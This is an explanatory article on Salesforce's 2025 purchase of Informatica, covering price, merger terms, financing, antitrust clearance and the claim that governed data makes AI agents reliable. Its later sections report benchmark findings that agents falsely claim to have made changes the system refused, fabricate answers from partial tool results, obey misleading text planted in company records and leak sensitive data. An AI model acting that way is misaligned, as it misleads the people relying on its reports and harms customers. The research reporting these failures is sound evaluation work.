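# Salesforce's acquisition of Informatica (2025)

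## The two companies, the price and the merger agreement

In 2025 Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells software for keeping track of customers, bought the data management company Informatica for $25 a share in cash. The two companies signed the agreement on 26 May and announced the deal, valued at about $8 billion, the next day. They closed it on 18 November, after regulators had cleared it. Salesforce wanted Informatica's tools chiefly to supply trustworthy data to AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks by reading data and acting in other software.

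### What each company sells

Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software. Sales teams use it to record customers, offers and purchases, and support teams use it to follow up complaints. Its other products include Slack, a workplace messaging service; MuleSoft, which connects applications so that an order entered in one reaches another; and Tableau, which turns data into charts. Data Cloud, which Salesforce renamed Data 360 in autumn 2025, combines a company's customer data from many systems. Agentforce is for building and running AI agents.

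Salesforce reported revenue of $37.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended on 31 January 2025, its last before the deal. Customer service software brought in $9.1 billion of that, sales software $8.3 billion, and integration and analytics products, including MuleSoft and Tableau, $5.8 billion.

Informatica, based in Redwood City, California, makes software that moves data between an organisation's systems, whichever vendor made them, and puts that data in order. A large organisation keeps its data in many systems that it acquired at different times, so the same customer may be "J. Smith" in the billing system and "Jane Smith", with an old address, in the support system. Much of what the software does depends on metadata, which is data that describes other data, such as what a field means, where it came from and who may use it.

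A data catalogue is a searchable inventory of an organisation's data and its metadata. An analyst might use it to find the table that holds last year's refunds. Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it has changed since. Data quality tools check records for errors, gaps and duplicates and help correct them. Master data management (MDM) reconciles conflicting records of the same customer, product or supplier, such as two entries for one customer with different addresses, into one agreed record. Data governance covers the rules on who may use which data for what purpose, and the tools that enforce them.

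Informatica had more than 5,000 customers in nearly 100 countries, including over 80 of the Fortune 100, according to the joint announcement (Salesforce, 2025). It was still small compared with Salesforce, with revenue of $407 million in the second quarter of 2025, less than 2% more than a year earlier. At the end of June 2025, its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscription contracts in force on a given date, was $1.72 billion (Informatica, 2025). Total ARR had grown only 3.1% in a year, while cloud ARR had grown 28.2% to $901 million. These figures imply that non-cloud ARR fell by about 15%, from roughly $965 million to $820 million. Customers were moving from Informatica's older software to its cloud service, and most of the cloud growth offset that decline.

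### Ownership and the talks of 2024

The private equity firm Permira and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board (now CPP Investments) took Informatica private in 2015 for about $5.3 billion, according to AP News' *Salesforce is buying Informatica in deal worth approximately $8 billion* (2025). Informatica then had about $1 billion in revenue, only about half of it recurring. According to Permira (2025), the recurring share had risen above 95% by 2025, and the subscription business was about twelve times its 2015 size. Permira was a seller and published these figures three days after the sale became public, but Informatica's accounts also show the shift to subscriptions.

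Informatica returned to the stock market in 2021, but the two investors kept control. Just before the deal, Permira held around a third of the shares and the Canadian fund around 25%, according to Capital Brief. Any buyer therefore had to satisfy both owners, who had held the company for a decade.

Salesforce first tried to buy Informatica in the spring of 2024. News of advanced talks broke on 11 April, when Informatica's shares were trading close to record highs at $39.80. The talks ended within days because the companies could not agree on a price, according to Sharecast's *Takeover talks between Salesforce and Informatica fall through*. Capital Brief, following the Wall Street Journal, put the sum under discussion at around $10 billion, while CRN's *Salesforce, Citrix Parent Jockey For Informatica* put it at roughly $11 billion. Informatica had about 303 million shares at the time. If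 these figures cover only the value of the shares, they come to between $33 and $36 a share, below the market price. That gap would help explain why the owners did not sell.

Informatica's shareholders did worse by waiting. The company's shares lost as much as 59% of their value after the earlier talks with Salesforce failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Reaches an $8 Billion Deal to Buy Informatica* (2025), and they traded between $16 and $19 in the months before the deal.

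On Friday 23 May 2025, Bloomberg News reported that Salesforce and Informatica were talking again. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters the same day that Informatica was exploring a sale after renewed interest from several suitors. Cloud Software Group, the parent of the software company Citrix, had also reportedly expressed interest in a purchase, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025). Salesforce and Informatica signed the merger agreement the following Monday.

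### What $25 a share amounted to

A takeover premium is the margin by which the offer exceeds the market price, so it depends heavily on which day's price is used. AP News calculated a premium of about 11% over the last close before the announcement, $22.55 on Friday 23 May. But the shares had jumped about 17% that Friday because of the reports about the talks, so the closing price already included part of the premium.

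Thursday's close is the better base for calculating the premium because it came before the talks were publicly known. CRN's *Salesforce CEO Says $8B Informatica Buy Will Create ‘Most Complete’ AI Data* puts that close at $19.10, which makes the premium 30.9%. Bloomberg Law gives 30%, which implies a slightly higher close.

The price of $25 a share was 35% below the $38.48 at which Informatica traded in April 2024, and 37% below the $39.80 of 11 April that year. It was also about a quarter to a third below the $33 to $36 that the reported figures for the first talks imply. Investors disagreed on whether Salesforce got a bargain or the market had been right to mark Informatica down.

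Salesforce described the headline figure of $8 billion as Informatica's equity value, meaning the price of the shares alone, "net of Salesforce's current investment in Informatica". Informatica had 304.7 million shares outstanding in late July 2025, which come to $7.6 billion at $25 each. Most of the difference is presumably employees' options and stock awards, which a count of outstanding shares leaves out. The $8 billion also excludes the Informatica shares that Salesforce already owned. In its accounts for the purchase, Salesforce valued this holding at $62 million, which is about 2.5 million shares at the deal price and less than 1% of the company.

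Informatica's debt made a much larger difference. A buyer of all a company's shares also takes on its loans. Informatica's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the company's quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), listed a term loan of $1.81 billion at the end of June. Adding the loan to the $8 billion gives a gross cost of about $9.8 billion. Salesforce would also acquire Informatica's $1.34 billion in cash and investments, which reduced the net cost to around $8.5 billion.

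The final accounts came out a little lower. Salesforce recorded the purchase as follows in its annual report for the year to January 2026.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash paid | 9,538 |
| Salesforce's earlier stake | 62 |
| Employee stock awards counted as part of the price | 36 |
| Total | 9,636 |
| Less cash held by Informatica | −1,405 |
| Total after deducting that cash | 8,231 |

The cash payment is about $2 billion more than the outstanding shares cost at $25 each. Informatica's loan explains most of the difference. Salesforce listed no borrowings among the liabilities it took over, which suggests that it counted the loan repayment as part of the purchase price. The figures of $8 billion and $9.6 billion both refer to this deal, but only the second includes the money spent paying off Informatica's debt.

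By either measure this was Salesforce's largest purchase since it bought Slack for roughly $28 billion in 2021.

### The terms of the contract

Informatica filed the merger agreement with the SEC on 28 May 2025, attached to a Form 8-K, the report listed companies use to disclose major events. Following standard practice, Salesforce set up a subsidiary, Phoenix I Merger Sub, solely to merge it into Informatica. Informatica survived the merger as a company wholly owned by Salesforce, and each ordinary Informatica share became a right to $25 in cash. Informatica also had a special class of stock, Class B-2, with almost no economic value. Its holders received about a thousandth of a cent per share, or about $441 for all 44 million shares.

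Informatica's lead investors approved the merger by written consent, without the shareholder meeting that US companies normally call. Their 63.2% of the votes was enough to approve it. They held 190.7 million shares, worth about $4.77 billion at the deal price. Permira valued the stakes of the two investors and their co-investors at $4.7 billion. Informatica still had to send the other shareholders an information statement, on the SEC's Schedule 14C, to inform them of the decision, which they could no longer change.

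Shareholders who thought $25 a share was too low had one remedy left, appraisal under section 262 of Delaware's corporation law. A shareholder who has not consented to a merger can refuse the merger price and ask a court to determine the fair value of the shares, which may be higher or lower.

Salesforce took over employees' unvested stock awards, which are promises of shares that employees earn by staying with the company. It valued these awards at $330 million but counted only $36 million toward the purchase price. It treats the other $294 million as pay for future work and spreads the expense over the employees' remaining service periods. This is one reason the final cost, $8.2 billion net of cash, is lower than an estimate based on the headline figure.

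The written consent had secured shareholder approval before the deal became public, so only regulatory clearances and other customary closing conditions remained. The agreement contains a "Burdensome Condition" clause, a type of clause that limits what a buyer must concede to regulators. If a regulator will approve a purchase only on terms that exceed the agreed limit, such as the sale of an important business, the buyer does not have to accept them and close. The clause protected Salesforce but left Informatica at risk of waiting months and then losing its buyer.

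The companies had until 26 May 2026, one year after signing, to close the deal, with two possible extensions. When they signed, they expected to close early in Salesforce's fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 February 2026, so the first deadline allowed for a delay of up to about four months.

Two termination fees split the remaining risk between the companies. Under one, Salesforce would owe Informatica $363 million, about 4.5% of the headline price, in certain cases where the agreement ended because required regulatory approvals were not obtained. The fee gave Informatica some compensation for the uncertainty it bore under the "Burdensome Condition" clause, and gave Salesforce a reason to work for approval.

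Informatica would owe Salesforce a fee of $253 million, about 3.2% of the price, in circumstances mostly involving a rival offer. In the example in Informatica's quarterly report, another buyer makes a genuine proposal, Informatica breaches the agreement, Salesforce terminates it for that reason, and Informatica signs or completes a sale to someone else within twelve months. Such a fee makes it more expensive to outbid the first buyer, because the new buyer ends up owning a company that has just paid the fee. It came to about 83 cents a share, a modest obstacle next to the $25 price. The lead investors' consent was probably a larger obstacle, since a rival could no longer hope to persuade shareholders to vote the merger down.

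### How Salesforce paid

Salesforce planned from the start to pay with its own cash and new debt, and told investors it did not expect the purchase to disrupt its programme of returning capital to them. On 20 June 2025 it arranged two unsecured loans from a group of lenders, with JPMorgan Chase as administrative agent. One provided up to $4 billion for 364 days and the other up to $2 billion for three years.

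Salesforce drew on neither until the closing, when it borrowed the full $6 billion. It used the money to pay Informatica's shareholders, repay Informatica's debt and cover fees and costs, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), filed the same day. Salesforce had to cover the remaining cash payment of about $3.5 billion from its own funds, partly offset by the $1.4 billion in Informatica's accounts.

The loans raised Salesforce's total debt from $8.4 billion to $14.4 billion. Their floating interest rate averaged 4.42% up to the end of January 2026, and at that rate the interest would be about $265 million a year. Informatica had been paying about 6.5% a year on its own loan, based on its interest expense for the second quarter of 2025, so Salesforce saved some interest by paying that loan off with money borrowed at a lower rate. The larger of the two new loans was due in November 2026, a year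 after the closing, and the smaller one in November 2028.

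## The antitrust review and the closing in November 2025

The timing of the sale depended on the competition authorities, and Salesforce might owe Informatica $363 million if they blocked it. In the summer of 2025, lawyers and the specialist press discussed two ways the purchase might harm competition. Salesforce could use Informatica's tools against rivals whose customers rely on them, and it would own two competing sellers of integration software, Informatica and MuleSoft.

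### How the deal might have harmed competition

Antitrust lawyers call the worry about rivals a vertical concern. It arises when a company buys a supplier of something that its competitors, or their customers, need. For instance, a business that runs its sales team on Oracle's CRM software may use Informatica to bring in customer data from its billing and shipping systems. As Informatica's owner, Salesforce could charge that business more or be slow to update the connections to Oracle's products. Either tactic, known legally as foreclosure, could make Salesforce's own CRM software more attractive.

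Salesforce would need a motive as well as the ability to make Informatica work less well with rivals' systems. Informatica made its money by working with every vendor's systems, and customers could switch suppliers if the service got worse. Foreclosure would be profitable only if Salesforce gained more from extra CRM sales than it lost in Informatica subscriptions.

The law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Update Q2 2025* described Salesforce's position in CRM as dominant. Goodwin thought regulators under the previous administration might have spent a long time on the foreclosure theory, but it saw no obvious traditional competition problem. It suggested watching how long the review took for a clue to how the Trump administration would treat vertical mergers.

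The other concern is horizontal, meaning that the two companies sell the same kind of product. MuleSoft and Informatica both offer an integration platform as a service (iPaaS), cloud software that connects a company's applications and databases. In June 2025, the regulatory news service MLex pointed to this overlap in *Salesforce-Informatica iPaaS overlap could lead to US antitrust scrutiny*. A buyer who could use one seller's offer to bargain with the other would lose that leverage once Salesforce owned both.

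Salesforce has presented MuleSoft and Informatica as complementary, but their products partly overlapped. When it announced the closing, Salesforce (2025) described MuleSoft as a leader in application integration and in managing APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. It credited Informatica with data integration and governance. Application integration typically passes on single events as they happen, such as a new order, while data integration moves and reshapes large amounts of stored data. But Informatica also listed "API & Application Integration" among its own products in its report for the second quarter of 2025.

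Brad Weber, an antitrust partner at another US law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, told the news service Mergermarket in June that he expected the deal to go through unless the companies "really do compete head-to-head" (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). He did not rule out an extended investigation of an $8 billion technology deal, but thought the purchase was probably good for competition. He also read President Trump's executive order on AI as a sign that the agencies would be lenient with AI deals.

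A recent case gave some reason for caution about that prediction. In January 2025 the US Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, which also makes wireless networking equipment, for $14 billion. According to Goodwin, the two companies together held at most 26% of the market in dispute, below the 30% at which US agencies presume harm. The companies and the department settled in June 2025, about 17 months after the deal was announced, and HPE agreed to sell a business. Most of the investigation took place under the Biden administration, so the case is an imperfect guide. But a dispute of the same length would have taken Salesforce well past its first contractual deadline of May 2026.

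### The US filings and the German decision

Salesforce and Informatica each filed with the US authorities on 24 June 2025, according to MLex's *Salesforce, Informatica filed regulatory paperwork June 24, US SEC filing says* (2025). The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then to wait, normally 30 days, before closing. In this case the 30 days ended on 24 July without clearance.

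Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was the first to announce a decision, on 4 August. MLex's summary of its statement, *Salesforce’s Informatica acquisition cleared in Germany* (2025), reports that the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said Salesforce was only acquiring a portfolio that some of its rivals already had. Mundt said the authority had to clear the merger because several competitors had similar assets, capabilities and AI strategies.

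Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Cartel Office approved acquisition of Informatica by Salesforce* (2025), an entry in a database of government measures, describes the German review as an assessment of vertical integration in digital markets. Mundt's argument addresses the vertical concern fairly directly, since Salesforce can do little damage by withholding Informatica's tools if its rivals have equivalents. The argument also helps with the horizontal concern, because a customer unhappy with the combined company could switch to a competitor. How much it helps depends on how many of those competitors are strong in integration software, and the summary gives neither names nor market shares.

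### Why the US review took until late August

The US agencies ended the waiting period on 26 August, 63 days after the filings and before it was due to expire. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, gives the date.

Some investor sources suggest a slightly later date. Simply Wall St, a stock information site, reported that the agencies had granted early termination "as of August 28", and InsideArbitrage's *Event Driven Monitor* (2025), a newsletter about pending mergers, reported it on 29 August. These are probably the dates on which the news reached investors, and the official notice is the better source for the date of the decision.

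An early termination can come a month after the original deadline because the waiting period can be extended or restarted, which usually happens in one of two ways.

The agencies can issue a second request, a demand for extensive documents and data that often takes months to meet. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after they comply, unless the agencies end the waiting period early.

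Alternatively, the buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, a step known as pull-and-refile. This gives the agencies another 30 days to review the deal and may spare the companies a second request. A buyer that refiles within two business days does not have to pay the filing fee again.

The dates narrowly fit a pull-and-refile. If Salesforce withdrew its filing on Thursday 24 July and refiled on Monday 28 July, the last day allowed without a new fee, the new period would have run until 27 August, and the agencies would have ended it one day early. Had Salesforce refiled on Friday 25 July, the period would have expired on Monday 25 August, so the agencies could not have terminated it on 26 August.

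A second request would also explain the delay, but the agencies would have had to issue it and then drop the matter within about a month, which would be unusually quick. A pull-and-refile therefore seems more likely, but the public record does not settle the question. The FTC's notice gives only the parties, the date and a transaction number. Informatica's quarterly report includes a share count from 28 July, so it came out after the first deadline. It still listed the end of the HSR waiting period as a condition for closing, and its discussion of the antitrust approvals mentioned neither a refiling nor a second request.

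The agencies took longer over this deal than over some others filed at about the same time. The transaction numbers appear to follow the order of filing, and Salesforce's was 20251399. The agencies had cleared numbers 20251397 and 20251402 on 15 July, six weeks earlier. AT&T also had to wait for its purchase from Lumen Technologies, which had a lower number, 20251368, but did not get early termination until 13 August.

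By Goodwin's proposed measure, the result was somewhere in the middle. Nine weeks is too long for a deal that raised no questions and far too short for a full investigation. This suggests that the agencies wanted a closer look at something and were satisfied with what they found. They do not publish reasons when they grant early termination, so it is unknown whether they were looking at foreclosure, the overlap with MuleSoft or something else.

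### Austria, and what the clearances settled

Austria's review was the simplest. The companies notified the Austrian Federal Competition Authority of the merger on 31 July, according to the authority's *Salesforce, Inc.; Informatica, Inc* (2025). Affected businesses had 14 days to comment. The authority and the Federal Cartel Prosecutor had until 28 August to ask the Cartel Court for a full examination. Neither did, and the ban on closing the merger ended on 29 August.

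Germany and Austria handled the deal themselves, presumably because Informatica did not have enough sales in the EU to bring it before the European Commission. The Commission has sole jurisdiction over mergers above certain turnover thresholds, and national authorities normally review only those below them.

Of the three authorities, only the German one gave a substantive reason. The Austrian and US authorities chose not to intervene, which is consistent with Mundt's view of the market but does not endorse it. The FTC stated in its notice that neither US antitrust agency intends to act during the waiting period, but under the HSR Act both can still challenge a merger later, even after it has closed.

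The authorities were deciding whether customers would still have enough choice. They did not need to decide whether Informatica's tools make AI agents more reliable, as Salesforce argued, so clearance is not evidence for that claim. Mundt mentioned AI only to note that competitors had similar strategies. If anything, this reasoning counts against the idea that Salesforce was buying something unique, because having more alternatives to Informatica makes the deal easier to approve but also reduces the advantage Salesforce gains over companies that already have such tools.

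### From the last approvals to the delisting

By the end of August the companies had clearance in the United States, Germany and Austria, but they did not close the deal for another eleven weeks. Informatica had told investors that the deal also needed approvals in other countries where the two companies did business, but it had not listed them.

On 5 November, Informatica (2025) stated in its third-quarter results that closing was still "subject to the receipt of required regulatory clearances". Companies often repeat such wording until a deal closes, so it does not prove that an approval was outstanding. But shareholder consent and financing were already in place, so a remaining foreign approval is the most plausible reason for the wait. Neither the results nor Salesforce's announcement of the closing identifies the last authority to decide.

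Informatica's chief executive, Amit Walia, said of the process, “So far, fingers crossed, we haven’t had any challenges or stumbling blocks,” in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Informatica beats sales forecasts as Salesforce acquisition nears* (2025). He still expected the deal to close in early 2026.

Informatica had warned investors that customers might put off purchases and employees might leave while the sale was pending, and that any delay in closing could make this worse. By the end of June, it had spent $12 million on the merger, mostly on advisers and other professional services.

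Informatica's last results before the closing showed little sign of damage. Cloud ARR reached $968.6 million at the end of September, up 29.5% in a year and growing slightly faster than in the previous quarter, according to CRN's *With Salesforce Acquisition Pending, Informatica Reports Q3 Cloud Sales Growth* (2025). Informatica also made an operating profit of $60.9 million, after a loss of about $0.1 million in the second quarter. The number of cloud customers rose only 6% over the year, to 2,545, so most of the growth in cloud ARR came from higher average spending per customer. These figures cover only the first four months after the announcement. Many large customers sign contracts for a year or more, so some who had doubts about the new owner would not yet have had a chance to leave.

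Salesforce completed the purchase on 18 November 2025, less than six months after signing. In May it had forecast a closing no earlier than February 2026, but by November the companies had widened the forecast to include the last quarter of fiscal 2026 (November to January).

Informatica asked the New York Stock Exchange to suspend trading in its shares before the market opened that morning, according to Investing.com's *Salesforce completes acquisition of Informatica, delists company from NYSE* (2025). All of its directors and executive officers gave up their positions at the closing, though this was partly a formality, since Salesforce quoted Walia as Informatica's chief executive in its announcement that day.

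Informatica also planned to end its SEC registration, which would end its duty to publish quarterly and annual reports. Its results for the quarter to September 2025 were therefore the last it published as an independent company. Since then, investors have had to rely on Salesforce's figures to follow the business.

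## Salesforce's case that governed data makes AI agents reliable

Salesforce said it bought Informatica because AI agents make mistakes when a company's data is scattered, out of date or poorly described. When the deal closed, Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said that "without clean, connected, trusted data there is no intelligence – only hallucination." A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

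When Salesforce announced the deal in May 2025, it said AI needs three things from data. Transparency means people can see where data came from and how it has changed, which also matters to auditors. Understanding means an agent has enough metadata to interpret what it reads, for example to tell whether a price includes tax. Governance keeps the data consistent, accurate and secure. Steve Fisher, Salesforce's president and chief technology officer, said this would let businesses automate more complex processes and make more reliable decisions with AI.

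The argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots. An employee may notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may send money itself, and do the same for every customer whose record has the same fault.

Benioff went further in Salesforce's announcement of the closing, saying, "When companies get their data right, they get their AI right." This implies that good data is enough to make agents reliable. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that bad data misleads them.

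### An invented refund request

In an invented example, Dana Reyes renews a $600 annual service plan on 1 September and asks for a refund on 15 October, 44 days later. The seller's AI agent finds three records.

| System | Name | Address | Refund terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Dana Reyes | 12 Oak Street | Within 30 days |
| Billing | D. Reyes | 48 Mill Road | Within 60 days |
| Support | Dana Reyes | 7 Elm Court, no postcode | No refunds |

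The billing record is correct, so the agent should send a cheque for $600 to 48 Mill Road. Informatica's tools would help it reach that result in five steps.

1. **Catalogue.** The agent looks up "refund terms" and finds that the billing system holds the contract in force. Without this entry it might use the CRM record and reject a valid request.
2. **Lineage.** The CRM system copied its terms from the billing system in June, before Reyes renewed. The support record came from a system that the seller retired in 2022. This history keeps the agent from acting on an outdated copy.
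3. **Quality checks.** A check flags the missing postcode and the conflicting refund terms. This prevents the agent from posting a cheque to an incomplete address or treating a doubtful value as certain.
4. **MDM.** The software matches the three records as one person and keeps the address from the latest payment. It also keeps Dana Reyes apart from Daniel Reyes, another "D. Reyes" in the billing system. This prevents a payment to the wrong customer, or two payments to the same customer under different records.
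5. **Access policy.** The agent can read the contract and the payment date, but not Reyes's full card number or a salesperson's private notes. It cannot reveal what it cannot read.

The MDM step matters because a database query needs one exact customer identifier. According to *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company databases, a query with the wrong identifier can run without an error and still return a wrong or empty result. The paper recommends that when several customers match a name, the system pause and let a person choose.

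Even with all five steps in place, the agent still has to compare 44 days with 60, issue the refund once and tell Reyes truthfully whether the payment went through.

### What Informatica adds to Salesforce's own metadata

Salesforce's software already included metadata that defines objects (such as a customer account), the fields in each object and the relationships between them. Salesforce credited this metadata with helping Agentforce give accurate answers, but the metadata mostly covers Salesforce's own products. In the refund example, it would describe the CRM field for refund terms but not show that the billing system had a newer version of those terms.

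Informatica also collects metadata from other systems, including finance, human resources and logistics systems, according to heise online's *Salesforce Integrates Informatica into its Data Platform*.

Salesforce planned to connect Informatica to four of its products. Data Cloud would get a single data pipeline with master data management built in, and Agentforce would get unified metadata from across the company. Informatica would also standardise and check the data that passes through MuleSoft, and give Tableau users more context for the figures in their charts.

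Customers could already use Informatica's tools alongside Salesforce's. Salesforce argued that a partnership was not enough and that its plans needed "deep, native integration". The case for buying Informatica rather than partnering with it therefore depends on how much that integration adds.

### Experiments with better and worse data

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the value of metadata directly by asking models the same questions with and without it. The 100 questions were about a sample retail database of 25 tables, and each model had one attempt per question to write a database query that answered it. In one condition, the model received only the table definitions. In the other, it also received a document of about 9,000 characters that explained, for example, how to calculate a return rate and which table to use for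 sales. The results cover 99 questions because the reference query for one was too large to run.

| Model | Table definitions only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The document made far more difference than the choice of model. Without it, models often added up the stock table's daily figures for stock on hand and got totals about a thousand times too high. Every record in the table was correct, so preventing the error required an explanation of what the numbers meant rather than cleaner data.

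Both authors work for Cube, which sells business descriptions of this kind, called semantic layers. An analyst wrote the document by hand, so the experiment supports using metadata in general, not Informatica's product specifically. The models still got almost a third of the questions wrong.

An earlier experiment, described in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), found an even larger effect. Juan Sequeda and colleagues at data.world, a data catalogue company, asked GPT-4 questions about an insurance database. The model answered 16.7% of them correctly from the raw database and 54.2% with a knowledge graph, a map of the business concepts and how they relate.

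dbt Labs, another seller of semantic layers, returned to this benchmark in 2026 with newer models, running 11 questions 20 times each. GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 84.1% to 100% with a semantic layer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 90.0% to 98.2%, according to Rumiantsau and Fokeev. The gain was much smaller than in 2023, perhaps because newer models need less help. But dbt Labs had also reorganised the underlying tables before comparing the two methods, which may have made the questions easier. It noted that a semantic layer can answer only questions about data that someone has already modelled.

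In *AgentCheck* (2026), university researchers Mazumder and Lia tested what happens when agents receive bad data. They ran five agent configurations through 120 scenarios, altering one tool response in each. On average, the agents coped in 19 of the 40 scenarios where the altered response was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, and in about 74 of the 80 with other faults, such as time-outs and malicious instructions. When asked for India's current population, three of the five presented a 2011 census figure as current, although the tool response included the year.

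Retrying failed requests fixed the weakest agent's time-outs, but the agent still handled only three or four of ten stale-data cases. This supports Salesforce's view that companies should correct data before an agent reads it. However, the models were small or old by late 2026, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-fault scenarios themselves. They treat their findings as a hypothesis.

Incomplete data can be worse for an AI agent than no data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that received partial results made up answers in as many as 38% of cases, while agents that met an outright refusal tended to report the failure honestly. A quality check that marks a result as incomplete might therefore prevent some fabrication by making the fault visible.

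### Errors that clean records do not prevent

In May 2025, the month Salesforce announced the acquisition, Salesforce's own researchers published evidence that clean data alone does not make AI agents reliable. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two Salesforce test environments with synthetic records, removed duplicates and checked that the entries were plausible. They then tested nine models on 19 kinds of sales and service task.

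Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, 58%, when the request contained all the necessary information. When the agent had to get details from a simulated user, the best result was 35%. The researchers examined 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in these conversations and found that in nine the agent had not obtained all the information it needed. Because the records were so clean, most of the failures probably had causes other than bad data.

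The agents also almost never refused requests for confidential information. In one customer-facing test, an explicit instruction to refuse raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

Those models are now old. In October 2026, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from another Salesforce team, tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks, again with synthetic records. They completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the higher scores do not measure progress directly.

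Customer support, which would include the refund example, was the hardest area, with an average of 56%. Wrong or missing actions were the most common failure for every system. In one run, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice, but its reply to the customer passed the check. Grading only the replies would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points for the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined more closely.

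A record can also pass every quality check and still be wrong. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which some important facts appear only indirectly. In one case, the contract record listed a customer's service credit as 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised a credit that worked out at 15%. An ordinary quality check would miss this error because 0% is a valid entry.

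The best agent answered 18 of 24 attempts at such questions correctly. Two questions required choosing among similar records, such as three renewal offers, only one of which the customer had signed. All the agents together answered these two correctly in 1 of 84 attempts.

The same researchers, who work for the company that makes the simulator, found that agents did well when a question or document stated every rule. Under those conditions, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly when they could run code. GPT-6 Astra got 24 right with code and only 8 without it. A catalogue supplies written rules, among other things, but in this test accuracy also depended heavily on the agent's other tools.

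*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same company, tested 19 models for misconduct on 41 business tasks, three times each. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. In 290 runs the model made a false claim, typically that it had made a change the system had refused. In 266 it followed misleading text that the researchers had planted in company records, and in 249 it sent sensitive data to the wrong audience. The researchers designed every task to tempt the agent into an error, so 40% is not an estimate of the violation rate in everyday work.

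Data governance can prevent some of these violations. An access policy can keep a confidential risk score away from an agent that does not need it. But an agent that needs the score to brief a salesperson could still pass it on to the customer. A catalogue could identify the support system as the authority on whether a ticket is open. That might have helped in one task, in which 16 of the 19 models relied on false chat messages instead of the ticket record. But a catalogue would not stop an agent from falsely reporting its own actions.

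### Salesforce's turn to fixed rules

Salesforce has increasingly emphasized deterministic software, which always gives the same result for the same input. Agentforce 360 includes a programming language, Agent Script, that allows "more determinism and more control", according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025). Developers can use it to specify the steps an agent must follow.

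Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing at Salesforce, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, which drew on a report in The Information. According to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce called this account an oversimplification.

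But Salesforce has itself described similar problems. Its *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes an agent the company built to quiz its sales staff on new products. Salesforce could give the agent all the relevant documentation, but the agent still drifted from its purpose as it dealt with staff.

In December 2025, weeks after Benioff said that companies with the right data get their AI right, Salesforce took a more cautious position. It wrote in *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) that agents need reasoning, trusted data and deterministic execution, and that the system breaks down without any one of them. This position fits the experiments much better than Benioff's claim does.

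Benioff made the same argument in August 2026, when Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic to make its data and workflows available in Claude. "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason," he said. When Claude acts in Salesforce through this integration, Salesforce's software applies the customer's business rules to the action.

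Good data is just as important with fixed rules. In the refund example, a rule could calculate the 44 days and block a second payment, whatever the language model proposed. But if the rule used the 30-day limit from the CRM record, it would reject Reyes's request every time.

### What Salesforce has shipped since the closing

Six months after the acquisition closed, some of the planned connections were ready, but an important one was not. At Informatica's annual conference in May 2026, Salesforce (2026) gave this timetable.

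| Function | What it does | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data 360 Connector and Scanner | Moves data between Data 360 and other systems and records its lineage | Available |
| Agent Fabric Context Catalog | Lists data, AI agents and the policies for both in one place | Available |
| Data Quality Agent | Turns rules written in ordinary language into data checks | Available |
| MDM integration with Data 360 | Combines Informatica's agreed records with Data 360 | Due in the third quarter of 2026 |
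| Metadata Enrichment Agent | Fills in missing descriptions and sensitivity labels in the catalogue | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Data Steward Agent | Matches records and resolves quality problems | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The delay to MDM matters because this is the step that would establish which customer Reyes is.

Even before that integration, agents can use Informatica's functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call outside tools. One MCP service gives agents access to MDM so that they do not act on duplicate records, according to Tech Edition's *Informatica extends headless data management across AWS and Microsoft AI services*. Informatica (2026) has also released a function that applies a company's access policies to Tableau tables.

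Salesforce has offered customer endorsements but few measurements. In the May announcement, an executive at the publisher Hearst praised the ability to call data management functions from other software, and a manager at the Dutch bank Rabobank said Informatica was helping the bank prepare for the future. Neither gave an error rate or a comparison with earlier performance. Salesforce also cited a survey in which 61% of data leaders said better data made it easier to move AI pilots into production, but the survey measured opinion rather than how well the agents worked.

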